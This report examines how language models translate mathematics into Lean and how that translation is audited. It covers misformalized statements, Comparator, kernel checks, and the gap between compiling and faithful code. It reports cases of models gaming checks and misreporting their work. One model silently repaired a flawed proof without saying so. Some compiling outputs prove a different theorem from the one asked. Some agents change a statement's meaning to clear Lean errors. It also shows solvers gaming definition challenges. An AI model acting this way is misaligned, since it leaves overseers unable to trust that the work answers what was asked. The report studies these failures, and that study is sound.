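# Failures and human auditing in the autoformalization of mathematics by language models

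## What a Lean check certifies and what translation adds

Autoformalization is the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language exact enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. The input can be a theorem, a definition, a proof or a whole textbook. Large language models now do the translating, often into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models state theorems and write proofs for the computer to check.

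Wu, Jiang and colleagues introduced language models to the field in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). They used OpenAI's Codex to translate competition problems for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant older than Lean, and judged 38 of 150 translations perfect. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced in 11 days, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

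Lean's check very reliably verifies that a formal theorem follows from the axioms, but it does not verify that the theorem matches the one in the paper. A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the text it translates. A formal statement or definition that compiles but means something other than its author intended is a misformalization.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

An ordinary written proof leaves most steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so in practice only a computer can check it. Writing one by hand used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

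A very small Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement stands between the colon and the `:=`. Everything after the `:=` is the proof, here the single word `rfl`, which suffices because both sides compute to the same number. A statement can also stand by itself:

```
def TwoPlusTwoIsFive : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

This line also compiles. `Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, and "2 + 2 = 5" is a well-formed but false proposition. The line names the proposition without proving it. People confuse naming a proposition with proving it often enough that the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for anyone who believes they have proved something in Lean, includes a warning about it with this same equation. Mathematicians add to the confusion by using the word "theorem" for both a claim and a proved claim.

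The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so `theorem oops : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry` compiles with a warning. Lean users routinely and legitimately use it to write down a statement before proving it.

Lean's kernel decides whether a proof is valid. It is small compared with the rest of Lean, which mostly helps people and models write proofs. Bugs in those other parts, or nonsense from a language model, don't let a false theorem through, because the kernel rechecks the finished proof from the beginning. The 2026 lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes this arrangement as the model proposing and the kernel deciding. A bug in the kernel itself could let a false theorem through, and AI models turned out to be good at finding such bugs in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) therefore recommends also running proofs through several independent checkers,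 which are separately written programs that repeat the kernel's work.

A Lean proof is valid relative to the axioms it uses. Ordinary Lean proofs may use three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient. Any user can add another axiom in one line, including a false one, from which every statement follows. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether any of its dependencies contain a `sorry`. This is useful because Lean's editor puts a double check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on has no proof, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

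A statement about prime numbers or compact sets also needs formal definitions of those terms, and most Lean users take them from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017, and by Hales's count it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. Human experts review those definitions, so a reader can reasonably take `Nat.Prime` in a Lean statement to mean "prime", but has no such assurance about a term that a language model has just defined.

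### A Fermat statement that is false

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years bringing Lean to other mathematicians, gives an example of how little it takes to get a statement wrong. It appears in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With slightly different symbols, it runs:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

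In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` start at 0, while many mathematicians start theirs at 1. Setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nor would it be enough to rule out the case where all three numbers are zero, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Each number has to be nonzero:

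```
def FermatCorrected : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n →
    a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

For natural numbers, the condition on c is redundant because two positive powers cannot add up to zero. For integers, it is needed because 1³ + (−1)³ = 0³. Mathlib has its own statement of the theorem, and the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the plan for a human-led formalization, gives the same three conditions in the case n = 3.

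Buzzard's false version compiles as a statement, but no proof of it can compile if the kernel is sound and the axioms are consistent. This makes the mistake fairly safe, because anyone who sets a model to prove the statement will find out when the model fails or returns the counterexample. The mistake becomes dangerous if the false statement is a hypothesis of another theorem. Anything follows from a falsehood, so that theorem is then provable whatever its conclusion.

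Other mistakes produce a statement that is true but much too easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the textbook sentence that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version has to add that the set is nonempty, which the English sentence omits because human readers don't need it. Without that condition the Lean statement is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur. A third version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it only requires that for each point y there is some point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can equal y. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a simpler example, a theorem that p is odd if p is prime and p = 4. It is vacuously true because no number meets both conditions. The kernel will accept proofs of these last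 two statements, and rechecking won't reveal the mistakes because the proofs are valid.

### Translating a statement, proving it, translating a text

People use "autoformalization" for at least three different jobs.

Statement translation turns an informal claim into a formal one. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) defines a successful translation as a Lean statement that compiles, leaves its proof as `sorry`, and expresses the same mathematical claim as the source. A computer can confirm the first two conditions, but the third requires a judgement about meaning.

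In proof search, the formal statement is already fixed, and the task is to find any proof of it that the kernel accepts. The model may also get an informal proof as a hint. Models have improved most visibly at this task, partly because the kernel gives immediate feedback on whether they have succeeded.

Translating a whole text is far more demanding. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, require that the translation preserve the mathematical content of every definition, theorem and proof in a paper or book. If the purpose is to validate the written proofs, the formal proofs must also correspond to the written arguments.

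Success at proof search does not imply success at either of the other jobs. The formal statement is an input to the search, so a proof of it cannot show that the translation was right. A proof does usefully rule out translation errors that make the statement false, but not those that make it weaker or empty. *The Faithfulness Gap* points out that well-known tests of theorem-proving models, such as miniF2F, measure proving ability on the assumption that the formal statement is correct, so they cannot detect errors in it. Under the grading instructions of *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), whether a formalization is faithful does not depend on whether the mathematics is true or the proof succeeds, so even a false conjecture can be translated faithfully.

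Bastounis and colleagues wrote a flawed proof of a true theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong (at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1), and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They gave the proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra as their own and asked for it in Lean. The model returned Lean code that compiled, but it had silently switched to the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and proved the theorem from that.

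Their second example starts from a correct proof that, for a real symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least zero. The written proof changes basis so that A becomes diagonal and the trace becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof instead expands the trace as the sum of the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ and uses the symmetry of A to turn each product into the square of aᵢⱼ. Both proofs are correct, but they differ, so the Lean proof is no evidence about the eigenvalue argument.

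Two small exchanges with one model show that this can happen without any warning from Lean, but not how often it does. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true loses nothing, and may even prefer the repaired proof. Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But mathematicians also read papers for their lemmas and methods, and a referee who accepts a paper because "it has been checked in Lean" may be approving an argument that no machine has checked. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats fidelity to the written reasoning as what makes a formal proof useful for more than establishing whether the theorem is true.

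Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do). The difficulty arises because a translator has to resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose. This result concerns the general problem and does not give an error rate for ordinary papers, whose ambiguities a specialist can often settle easily.

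Developers try to prevent this problem by instructing their models. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the model to weaken a hypothesis, choose definitions that make the goal vacuous, or swap the claim for a weaker corollary. It also includes the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." This is good advice, but someone still has to check whether the model followed it.

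### Buzzard's four questions

In the same November 2026 post, Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it, before believing that a theorem "is correct because it was checked in Lean".

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | A person who understands the mathematics and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Lean's build command, on a large enough machine |
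| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | A tool such as Comparator, given a trusted copy of the statement |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Independent checkers, unless they all share the bug |

A machine can do the last three, but they still take some care. Compiling a project runs someone else's code, which could in principle delete files, so Buzzard does it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. Size can also be an obstacle, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores for Anthropic's Fermat proof. A project can also build without errors while the file containing the main theorem is outside the build, in which case Lean never checks it. The Lean community guide has a separate item for this.

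The third question covers cheating as well as oversight. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that someone can redefine the natural numbers or addition in a file and then prove a statement that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. On the fourth question, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now ships with four additional kernels and that one command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs a project through all of them.

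Answering the first question takes a statement audit, in which a human expert reads the headline theorem (the formal statement that the code is supposed to prove) and the definitions under it, and judges whether they match the paper. This takes a competent reader a minute for the two-line Fermat statement, but it can take far longer. Buzzard's post mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib does not yet have all the concepts involved. All of that code is needed just to state the conjecture, and an error in any definition that the statement uses could change its meaning.

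Mathlib's maintainers have already audited the statements it contains, including its versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For any other statement, according to the Lean community guide, verification must include confirmation by a Lean expert.

How much expertise that takes depends on whose theorem it is. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) reports that about 10 hours of classes, in which he says he was probably the worst student, were enough for him to check confidently that his research papers had been formalized correctly in Lean. But Taylor was checking his own theorems and knew exactly what each one was supposed to mean. A stranger reading machine-written definitions in an unfamiliar field has a much harder task. Taylor also distinguishes full autoformalization from a semi-automatic kind, in which a person guides the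 definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. This directs human effort to whether the definitions and statements match their intended meaning, which the kernel cannot check.

### How Comparator works

Comparator is the standard tool for the third question. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built it to support a series of AI mathematics competitions, where contestants have a strong incentive to look for loopholes. It separates the person who specifies what must be proved from the party who claims to have proved it.

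The first party writes a challenge file. It contains the bare statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. For Fermat's Last Theorem it can be as short as this:

```
import Mathlib
theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := sorry
```

Here `FermatLastTheorem` is Mathlib's reviewed definition, so there is almost nothing left to audit. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page, part of a public set of problems for AI provers, states the theorem this way. The second party submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof, which may use any number of other files. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow, normally the three standard ones. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows.

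1. It compiles the challenge file inside a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution. Malicious code in the solution can run only inside the sandbox, and the remaining steps work on the exported data.
3. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they use, directly or indirectly. A solution that has redefined the natural numbers fails here, however innocent it looks on the page.
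4. It goes through the axioms behind each proof and rejects any that the configuration does not allow. A leftover `sorry` counts as an axiom, so it fails too.
5. It feeds the whole solution to the kernel again. With the `--paranoid` option of the version now built into Lean, several independently written kernels have to accept it as well.

If all this succeeds, the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file, using only permitted axioms, unless the sandbox leaked, Comparator has a fault, or every checker has the same bug. This answers the third and fourth questions about as well as possible.

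The check is useful only if the challenge file states the intended theorem. If the file contains Buzzard's false Fermat statement, no honest solution will ever pass. A proof of a line or two will pass every step, and every kernel will accept it, if the file instead contains the theorem about primes equal to 4. The Lean Language Reference therefore lists human error in the challenge file, or a misleading presentation of the theorem there, among the risks that remain after the strictest check available.

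In practice, people often extract the challenge file from a finished solution instead of writing it first. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* defends this as reasonably secure, though not perfect, because the reader gets a short file whose statement is easy to inspect, and Comparator still checks the proof against it. That seems right, but if the model that wrote the proof also wrote the challenge, nobody has independently specified what should be proved, and Comparator confirms only that the model proved the statement it chose. The only check that this statement matches the intended theorem is then a human reading of the challenge file.

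Some challenges ask the solver for a definition as well as a proof, and Comparator's documentation shows how easily a solver can game them. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill in a proposition, `ChallengeSolution`, and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if `ChallengeSolution` does. The challenge's author expects "true" or "false", but the solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if it holds, which takes one word, and Comparator accepts the proof. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills in a definition.

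## Correct proofs of wrong statements in a test on 823 textbook problems

Harmonic, an AI company, makes a prover called Aristotle. In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic wrote that Aristotle's proofs for the 2025 competition "did not require human checking since they were formally verified". That is reasonable when the statement is given in advance, but according to *The AI agent that proves software correct*, a user can also give Aristotle a problem in English and have it write both the Lean statement and the proof.

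Igor Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, ran Aristotle on 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's 1925 collection *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a proof that compiled without `sorry` for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formalizations stated the problem correctly. So for at least 30% of the problems, or about 250, Aristotle's code compiled without `sorry` but did not prove what the book asked for.

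In January, *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026), a report on Rivin's website, had announced "100% verification success" on 80 problems from the same book, a figure that counted finished proofs. Another model had drafted the statements, and Aristotle corrected errors in them before proving them, but the report describes no check that the corrected statements still matched the book.

### Three of the failures

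One problem asks for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any positive integer in exactly one way, using both pans of a balance. For example, an object of weight 5 together with the 3 and the 1 balances the 9, since 5 = 9 − 3 − 1. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but not that there is only one. The omission matters because weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can also weigh any positive integer, but not uniquely (3 = 2 + 1 = 4 − 1).

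Another problem is to prove that, when a and b have no common factor, the number of solutions of ax + by = n in nonnegative integers is either n/(ab) rounded down or one more than that. With a = 2 and b = 3, there are two solutions for n = 6 and one for n = 7. Aristotle defined a function `numSolutions` and proved some helper lemmas, but the code broke off before any theorem connected the function to the formula.

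The third example is an identity about Bernstein polynomials, where the sum runs over k from 0 to n:

∑ C(n,k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ (k/n − α)² = x(1 − x)/n + (x − α)²

Aristotle proved correct lemmas for it and mentioned the identity in the documentation, but never stated it as a theorem.

Rivin describes such failures as proofs of "a different theorem", which fits the weighing problem better than the other two. The code for the equation and for the identity has no headline theorem, so anyone who looks for one will notice, and Comparator would reject the code against any challenge file that contained the theorem. The weighing code is more dangerous because it has a complete theorem on the right subject, and Comparator would catch the missing uniqueness claim only if someone had written it into the challenge. Rivin does not report how many of the failures were of each kind, so we can't tell from the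 67.3% how many would fool a reader.

### Who judged the meaning

Rivin also scored seven general-purpose models and a pipeline of his own.

| Formalizations judged correct | System |
|---|---|
| 97.4% | Rivin's pipeline |
| 85.2% | GPT-5.4 |
| 73.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 67.3% | Aristotle |
| 50.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 32.7% | Kimi K2.5 |
| 22.2% | GLM-5 |
| 18.5% | DeepSeek v3 |
| 16.1% | MiniMax M2.5 |

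The test's author therefore also built the system that won it, which he offers to the public on a website. He describes its method only as "multi-agent reconciliation". If the pipeline checks its drafts with the same kind of judge that scored the test, its result will look better than it is.

Rivin does not say who or what that judge was. *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (Rivin, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the judge was Claude Opus 4.6. It read each problem, the book's solution and the formalizations by seven models, including itself, and gave a verdict on each formalization. The larger test probably also used a model as the judge, since nine systems and 823 problems make more than 7,000 formalizations. Rivin reports no comparison with human verdicts for either round.

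The earlier round shows how much a score can depend on how missing outputs are counted. GPT-5.4 scored only 38.3% on that round's 222 problems with clean text because Rivin counted missing outputs as failures. Of the 100 formalizations that GPT-5.4 returned, Claude judged 85 correct, close to the 85.2% in the later test. Faulty input also matters. Another 64 problems in that round had corrupted text, including 38 whose problem and solution did not belong together.

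Many of the errors Claude found were small. All seven models failed on a problem about sequences that spread evenly over an interval, most often because they used natural-number division to compute the proportion of the first n terms that fall in a given part of the interval. Lean rounds this division down, so the proportion is 0 unless all n terms fall in that part.

Another verdict looks too strict. The problem was to show that every convergent sequence has a subsequence whose terms are the partial sums of an absolutely convergent series. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that some subsequence has absolutely summable differences between consecutive terms. The two statements are equivalent, since those differences are the terms of the series after the first. Claude marked Gemini's version only partly correct because it did not mention the series.

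Human reviewers provide better evidence on Aristotle. *Beyond Compilation* tested it on 60 random statements from four university textbooks. Aristotle returned 59, of which 53 compiled, and a majority of three blinded reviewers judged 47 of those faithful. About one in nine compiling outputs was therefore wrong, a much lower rate than in Rivin's test. The statements came from different books and the judges were human, so the comparison cannot show whether Rivin's judge was too harsh or his problems were harder.

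### Compile rates in other tests

The main experiment in *Beyond Compilation* tests eight systems on 227 statements. An output is accepted if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For every system, the share of statements that compiled was higher than the share accepted, by between 1.3 and 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that had access to Mathlib search and Lean's error messages. It compiled 87.2% of the statements, and 57.7% were accepted.

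Human reviewers then read all 67 of the agent's outputs that compiled but failed the judges' check. They confirmed 54 as unfaithful, so at least 23.8% of all the statements ended up as code that compiled but had the wrong meaning. In one of these, a condition about loops introduces a loop but never uses it, so the condition always holds.

Lean's error messages accounted for much of this. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 54 of the 227 statements, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages as its only tool, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, but the number of compiled outputs that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error message by changing the statement's meaning. Across the settings with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of outputs from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. The extra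 steps may not be the cause, because harder statements also take longer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, found something similar on 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. GPT-5, with one attempt per exercise, produced at least one compiling declaration for 44.1% of them. OpenAI's Codex agent, which used the same model and retried after each error message, reached 95.5%. But Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's to be faithful, whether or not they compiled. The retries seem mostly to have fixed the Lean code without making the statements more faithful.

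Lee and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against experts, and they use its scores only to compare models. At least two of them checked each statement in the dataset they released. They had finished 430 exercises and found this checking the most laborious part of the project.

| Test | System | Compiled | Judged faithful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivin, 823 problems | Aristotle | 97.6% | 67.3% | Not stated |
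| *Beyond Compilation*, 59 outputs | Aristotle | 89.8% | 79.7% | Majority of three people |
| *Beyond Compilation*, 227 statements | GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | Two models |
| Lee and colleagues, 1,966 exercises | Codex | 95.5% | 51.2% | One model |
| *Beyond Compilation*, 227 statements | GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | One model |
| *Beyond Compilation*, 227 statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | One model |

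The last two rows show newer models, each with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2, also with a single attempt, scored 20.7% with the same judge, so progress has been fast. The remaining gap seems to come mostly from mistaken rejections by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 outputs that compiled but were rejected by the judge, and classified only 4 as translation errors.

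This review is weaker evidence than a human audit. Opus reviewed its own outputs among others, and on outputs people had already labelled, it missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the outputs the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, it would be wrong to assume that today's best models mistranslate a third of textbook statements because Aristotle did in March.

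### What goes wrong in longer projects

A model has more chances to change the meaning when it formalizes a textbook or research project, because it has to write definitions as well as theorems. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an agent formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The agent completely formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements.

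Meek and colleagues inspected a sample and found three recurring kinds of error, each of which makes the task easier. Some formalizations were incomplete, such as a Lean definition that covered only one of the three quantities in the book's definition. Others added hypotheses, such as a bound on the size of a matrix that the book's theorem does not have. The agent also replaced a theorem about n × n matrices for every n with seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7.

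In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 197 formalizations from 18 real Lean projects, using the projects' development records to find likely errors. They labelled 110 as unfaithful. The most common problems were mismatches in the conditions under which a result applies (48) and wrong formulas or bounds (30).

One example concerns a sequence of random steps. The Lean theorem assumed that the information available at each step determines that step, and that the step's average, given that information, is zero. A quantity determined by the available information equals its average given that information, so the theorem applied only when every step was zero. The project later repaired the theorem in a change with "Fix vacuity" in its title.

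Not all the studies use the same definition of an error. Meek and colleagues accept a formal theorem that is strictly stronger than the textbook's, since it implies the textbook result, while Qiu and colleagues count such a theorem as unfaithful. Both rules are sensible, but the error rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### How model judges err

A model judge reads the informal text and the Lean code and decides whether they mean the same thing. This method is practical to run on thousands of statements. On the 59 Aristotle outputs in *Beyond Compilation*, the two-judge rule agreed with the human majority 54 times, while LeanScorer, another published method, agreed 45 times. People agreed with 44 of the two judges' 46 acceptances, but with only 4 of their 7 rejections of compiling outputs.

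The judge used by Meek and colleagues also erred by rejecting faithful statements. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of its verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two cases, the judge had misinterpreted a Mathlib convention.

Rejections become less informative as the translating models improve. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's compiling outputs is unfaithful, and that the judge rejects a share *f* of the faithful outputs and accepts a share *m* of the unfaithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

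e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If *f* and *m* are both 10%, 79% of rejections are real errors for a system that gets 30% of its outputs wrong. For a system that gets 1% wrong, only 8% are, so a person checking the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms. Meanwhile, the share of errors among accepted outputs falls from 4.5% to 0.1%.

GPT-5.2's verdicts on the newer models fit this calculation, but they were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 graded the two statements differently in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and one pair with identical text got a 10 and a 2.

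The choice of judge can affect a faithfulness score as much as the choice of translator. *FormalScience* (2026) compares two fairly weak judges, GPT-4.1-mini and a small Qwen model, on about 6,000 pairs of verdicts. The correlation between their verdicts was between 0.28 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. For the two strongest translators, GPT accepted the output and Qwen rejected it in more than 95% of the disagreements. A score from one uncalibrated judge is therefore weak evidence of how faithful the translations are in absolute terms.

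Judging faithfulness is harder in a large project. On the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, the best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7% of cases and missed 19% of the unfaithful formalizations. A prompt that asked for a structured comparison reduced the misses to 7%, but the share of false alarms among its rejections rose from 12% to 28%. The first prompt would suit someone who wants few false alarms, and the second someone who can have a person check every rejection. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and a person decided the cases in which it was unsure, so the scores partly measure agreement between two OpenAI models.

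A model can also reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason. GPT-6.1 Sol, with the longer prompt, gave the right verdict on 101 unfaithful formalizations, and a review by Astra found that 92 of its explanations matched the reference. In one of the other cases, the source required a finite integral domain, while the Lean version allowed number systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol dismissed this difference on the incorrect grounds that any such finite system can be made into a field. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, are a counterexample, because 1 + x is always 1, so 1 has no negative. The model then rejected the formalization for a different reason. Someone who used that explanation to repair the code would have left the actual error in place.

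Judges also need to see the right definitions. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the headline theorem is only `theorem main : MainStatement`, so all the content is in other declarations. The paper being formalized requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version drops that requirement. OpenAI, which published the code, acknowledged this in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project and still reported a match. Shen and colleagues' tool narrows the 4,550 declarations that the main theorem's file imports to the 24 that affect the statement's meaning. This should help human readers too, though the team has not yet measured how much it helps a judge.

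### How much human reviewers agree

All these error rates depend on human labels, and people disagree about faithfulness too. Pairs of reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* agreed on 76% to 91% of the Aristotle outputs. On 69 outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected, many of them borderline, pairs agreed only 70% to 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two of the three co-wrote the paper.

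One disputed statement was that any nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses but does not contain the identity. Two reviewers noticed this and gave the translation 5 and 2 out of 10. The third reviewer and Gemini both gave it 10.

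Lean checks later showed that a majority of the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful outputs. One used Mathlib's `HasSum` for a convergent series of real numbers, but `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, which the textbook did not assume. Both model judges and two of the three reviewers missed this. To catch it, a reviewer had to know how Mathlib defines `HasSum` as well as the mathematics.

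### Translating back and proving equivalence

A judge can compare two English statements instead of comparing English with Lean. In Meek and colleagues' version, one model sees only the Lean statement and translates it back into English. A model from a different family then compares that translation with the textbook.

Either translation can introduce an error, so a bad back-translation can make a faithful statement look wrong. Back-translation can also hide an error, because ordinary prose leaves out details that matter. For example, Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem could be translated back into a sentence that looks correct to anyone who starts the natural numbers at 1.

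The method also needs an original text written independently of the Lean. In one of the textbook projects that Meek and colleagues examined, the English text for 1,834 of 1,864 entries was a description written by the same system that wrote the Lean, so a match for those entries mainly shows that the system's outputs are consistent with each other.

A stricter method is to prove in Lean that two formal statements imply each other. This requires a reference statement that someone has already judged faithful. *Beyond Compilation* applies one such method, BEq, to 183 pairs of accepted translations, using human-confirmed outputs as the references. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 remain undecided, because a limited search can fail to find a proof that exists.

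Two statements can also be logically equivalent without meaning the same thing. Any two provable statements imply each other, so 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. BEq therefore also checks that the proof of each implication uses the statement it assumes.

*The Faithfulness Gap* proposes a method that needs no reference. A model writes test statements that should follow from the informal theorem or imply it, and a prover checks whether the same implications hold for the formal version. On 2,183 pairs, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful formalizations, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. A model judge detected 63.3%, and compilation alone detected 41.2%. These results are good, but the method's inventors obtained them on their own benchmark.

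The method has the same logical weakness, because it defines faithfulness as provable equivalence. The limit of 30 seconds per test keeps the prover from proving a hard theorem outright, but not an easy one. The limit also causes about 7% of the tests that do have a proof to time out.

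## How models formalize reworded, altered and faulty arguments

The tests on textbook problems used correct mathematics and one wording per problem, but people often want to check a rough draft that may contain a mistake. Three studies from 2026 changed the wording or the mathematics of the input and recorded the effect on the Lean output. A fourth pressed models to prove answers that did not follow from the premises.

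### A wrong step and its silent repair

From 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, change the middle step of this short proof to 2x = 16. A faithful Lean version keeps the mistake:

```
theorem kept (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  have step : 2 * x = 16 := by linarith
  linarith
```

Here `have` states an intermediate claim, and `linarith` looks for a proof by linear arithmetic. It finds none for 2x = 16, so Lean reports an error at the wrong step. A model that silently repairs the proof writes this instead:

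```
theorem repaired (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  have step : 2 * x = 14 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The repaired version compiles without a warning. Both versions have the same headline theorem, which is true, so the repaired one would pass a statement audit, Comparator and every independent checker. None of these compares the Lean proof with the written one. The kernel doesn't either, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* explains.

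Lean reports an error when a step is false, but also when the step is true and the model chose the wrong command to prove it, so an error message alone does not show which happened. Proving the step's negation confirms that the step is false, which is easy here because 2x = 14 rules out 2x = 16.

### Rewording a correct argument

Rewording a problem and its proof should not make the formalization worse. Gui and colleagues call such rewording a global perturbation and tested it on two standard collections, using 244 competition problems from miniF2F and 500 problems from MATH-500. Two language models each rewrote every statement and proof twice, once freely and once as numbered steps, which gave five versions of each problem including the original.

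Seven systems then translated every version into Lean. Four were small models trained to prove statements already written in Lean: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and two sizes of Kimina-Prover. The other three were the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro and two systems built to translate whole proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow. An output counted as fully correct if it compiled and a model judge found that both its statement and its proof matched the source.

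On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rate of fully correct outputs rose from 1.2% with the original wording to 12.7% with one of four rewrites, while ProofBridge's rate fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini on the original wording but lower on all four rewrites.

Some of this variation is chance, because the same input can produce a correct formalization on one run and an incorrect one on another. To measure this, Gui and colleagues ran three of the systems eight times on each input. Two ProofBridge outputs for the same miniF2F wording differed in whether they were fully correct 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for outputs from different wordings. Rewording raised this rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for all three systems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was not one of the three, but its jump from about 3 correct problems to 31 looks too large to be chance.

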